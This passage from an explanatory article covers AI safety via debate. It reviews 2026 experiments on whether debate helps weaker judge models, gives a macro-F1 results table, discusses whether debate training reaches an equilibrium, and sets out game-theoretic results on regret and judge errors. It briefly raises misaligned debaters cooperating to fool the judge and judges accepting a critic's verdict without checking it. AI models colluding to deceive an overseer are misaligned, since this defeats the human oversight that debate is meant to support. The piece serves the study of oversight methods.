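Debate also needs a judge who can make use of it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested eight combinations of debater, judge and subject without training any models. One debater, Alice, proposed a solution, and the other, Bob, could agree or disagree with it, so neither had to argue against their own opinion. In the comparison condition, Alice defended her solution without Bob.

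The judges were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Missed cases and false alarms lower each score. This prevents a judge from scoring well by agreeing with everything. One judge always sided with the lone adviser and was correct 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

| Subject | Debater and judge | Solution only | Alice defends it alone | Debate |
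|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
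| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate was clearly better than a lone defense in five of the eight rows. However, the judge sometimes did worse with a lone defense than with no defense. In the fourth row, debate only brought the judge back to the level it reached by reading the solution alone. In the fifth, the judge would have done better without the debate. The results for the two puzzle rows and the larger Qwen models are therefore better evidence for debate than the count of five.

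Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once the judge is above a level of ability that depends on the subject. A judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't by itself determine whether it is above that level. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their earlier paper on the puzzle and programming results, reports that Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles but gained a great deal from debate, while the smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

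The paper gives two conditions that explain the difference better. Bob must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what Bob says. When researchers reviewed correct verdicts from full debates, they found that the judges that benefited had worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of them. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed from sessions with a lone adviser, but in only 31% of those from debates, where it mostly summarized the two sides. The paper covers only five combinations, so these conditions are a plausible hypothesis but not yet a dependable rule.

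Later results cast some doubt on how much even the better judges check. Across three model pairs, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it identified correctly) fell when Bob was wrong, from 88% to 47% for the larger Qwen pair. Bob is more likely to be wrong about hard problems, so this doesn't prove that he misled the judge. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted his opinion without checking the solution for itself, as they had told it to do. If so, the verdict mostly reflects Bob's opinion rather than the judge's own standards.

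A commenter also objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is more like a helpful second evaluator than a player in the adversarial game from 2018. This is consistent with the tests, in which rebuttals added almost nothing. The July 2026 experiment suggests that a critic trained only to win might be much less useful.

### Whether training reached an equilibrium

To test for an equilibrium, researchers could freeze Alice, train new versions of Bob against her until they stop improving, and then do the same with the roles reversed. If neither side gained much, the pair would be close to an equilibrium, at least against opponents that this kind of training can find. None of the 2026 experiments reports such a test.

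The DeepMind researchers matched one debater, Alice, against versions of the other, Bob, from slightly earlier and later in training, up to 5% of the run apart. At first, later versions of each debater did better against the same opponent. After about 40% of training, the researchers saw no consistent improvement and no clear sign that the debaters were cycling between strategies, as players can in rock-paper-scissors.

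This is encouraging, but debaters can also stop improving because they no longer learn much from the judge's verdicts. The researchers found some evidence for this when they trained Bob alone, with the true answers available. He became good at recognizing whether Alice was right, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A stronger critic might still have found arguments that Bob never found in training.

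The word limit also changes which equilibrium the debaters could reach. A pair of strategies that is stable when Bob can write 100 words might not be stable when he can write 1,000, and the preliminary runs suggest it wouldn't be. Optimal play under the 100-word limit shows what Bob can make the judge believe within that limit.

Alice's starting point seemed to matter less. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, training still brought her to about the same peak accuracy, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a habit the model has learned. In the companion post, they add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win. Debaters that are already misaligned might cooperate to fool the judge.

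Game theory gives some reason to think that debaters could approach an equilibrium even though nobody can list every possible argument. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies games with a huge number of moves. It measures a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned over repeated rounds by always using the single best move. If both players keep their average regret low in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

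Suppose each move is a text of 1,000 bits, so the number of possible moves, N, is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An efficient player who always picks the exact best reply to the opponent's past moves may have regret of about √N, or 2⁵⁰⁰, which is far too large to be useful. Adding random noise before choosing the best reply makes the player harder to exploit and reduces the regret over T rounds to roughly √(T ln N). Since ln N is about 693, the average regret per round would fall to around 0.1 after 70,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

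Chen and colleagues assume that an oracle finds the best reply in one step, but finding that reply is the hard part for a real debater. They also keep the payoffs fixed. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that this setup leaves out much of what training has to do. The debaters don't know the judge's standards in advance and must learn them from one verdict at a time, each about a new question. They may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

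The paper describes cases in which two debaters can't learn the right answers if each tries to win, but make only a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate. When they cooperate, one debater, Bob, still raises counterarguments, but he chooses them to help both debaters learn what the judge accepts.

Judge errors also do more harm in this kind of learning than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labels. For any fixed number d above 1, the paper constructs a problem that the debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives wrong feedback in k rounds, the debaters may make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 20 and 100 errors by the judge, that is on the order of 2,000 mistakes, whereas 100 wrong labels in ordinary learning need not cause many more than 100 extra mistakes in the long run.

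The rules of a debate may affect how easy an equilibrium is to find. Li and colleagues expect their protocol, in which honest play is best against any opponent, to be more stable in training than prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou's failed attempt to train prover-estimator debate fits this expectation, but their models were too small to test it properly. The 2018 digit experiment probably came closer to optimal play than any of the language-model experiments, because its debaters could search thousands of continuations of a very short game.

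The 2026 experiments all used problems with known answers because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. In a debate about a research plan or a moral question, a developer would see Alice's reward rise without knowing whether her answers were getting better. The DeepMind researchers suggest training with small models, keeping a more powerful model out of training, and treating its judgments as correct. That could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it would miss any mistakes the two models share.
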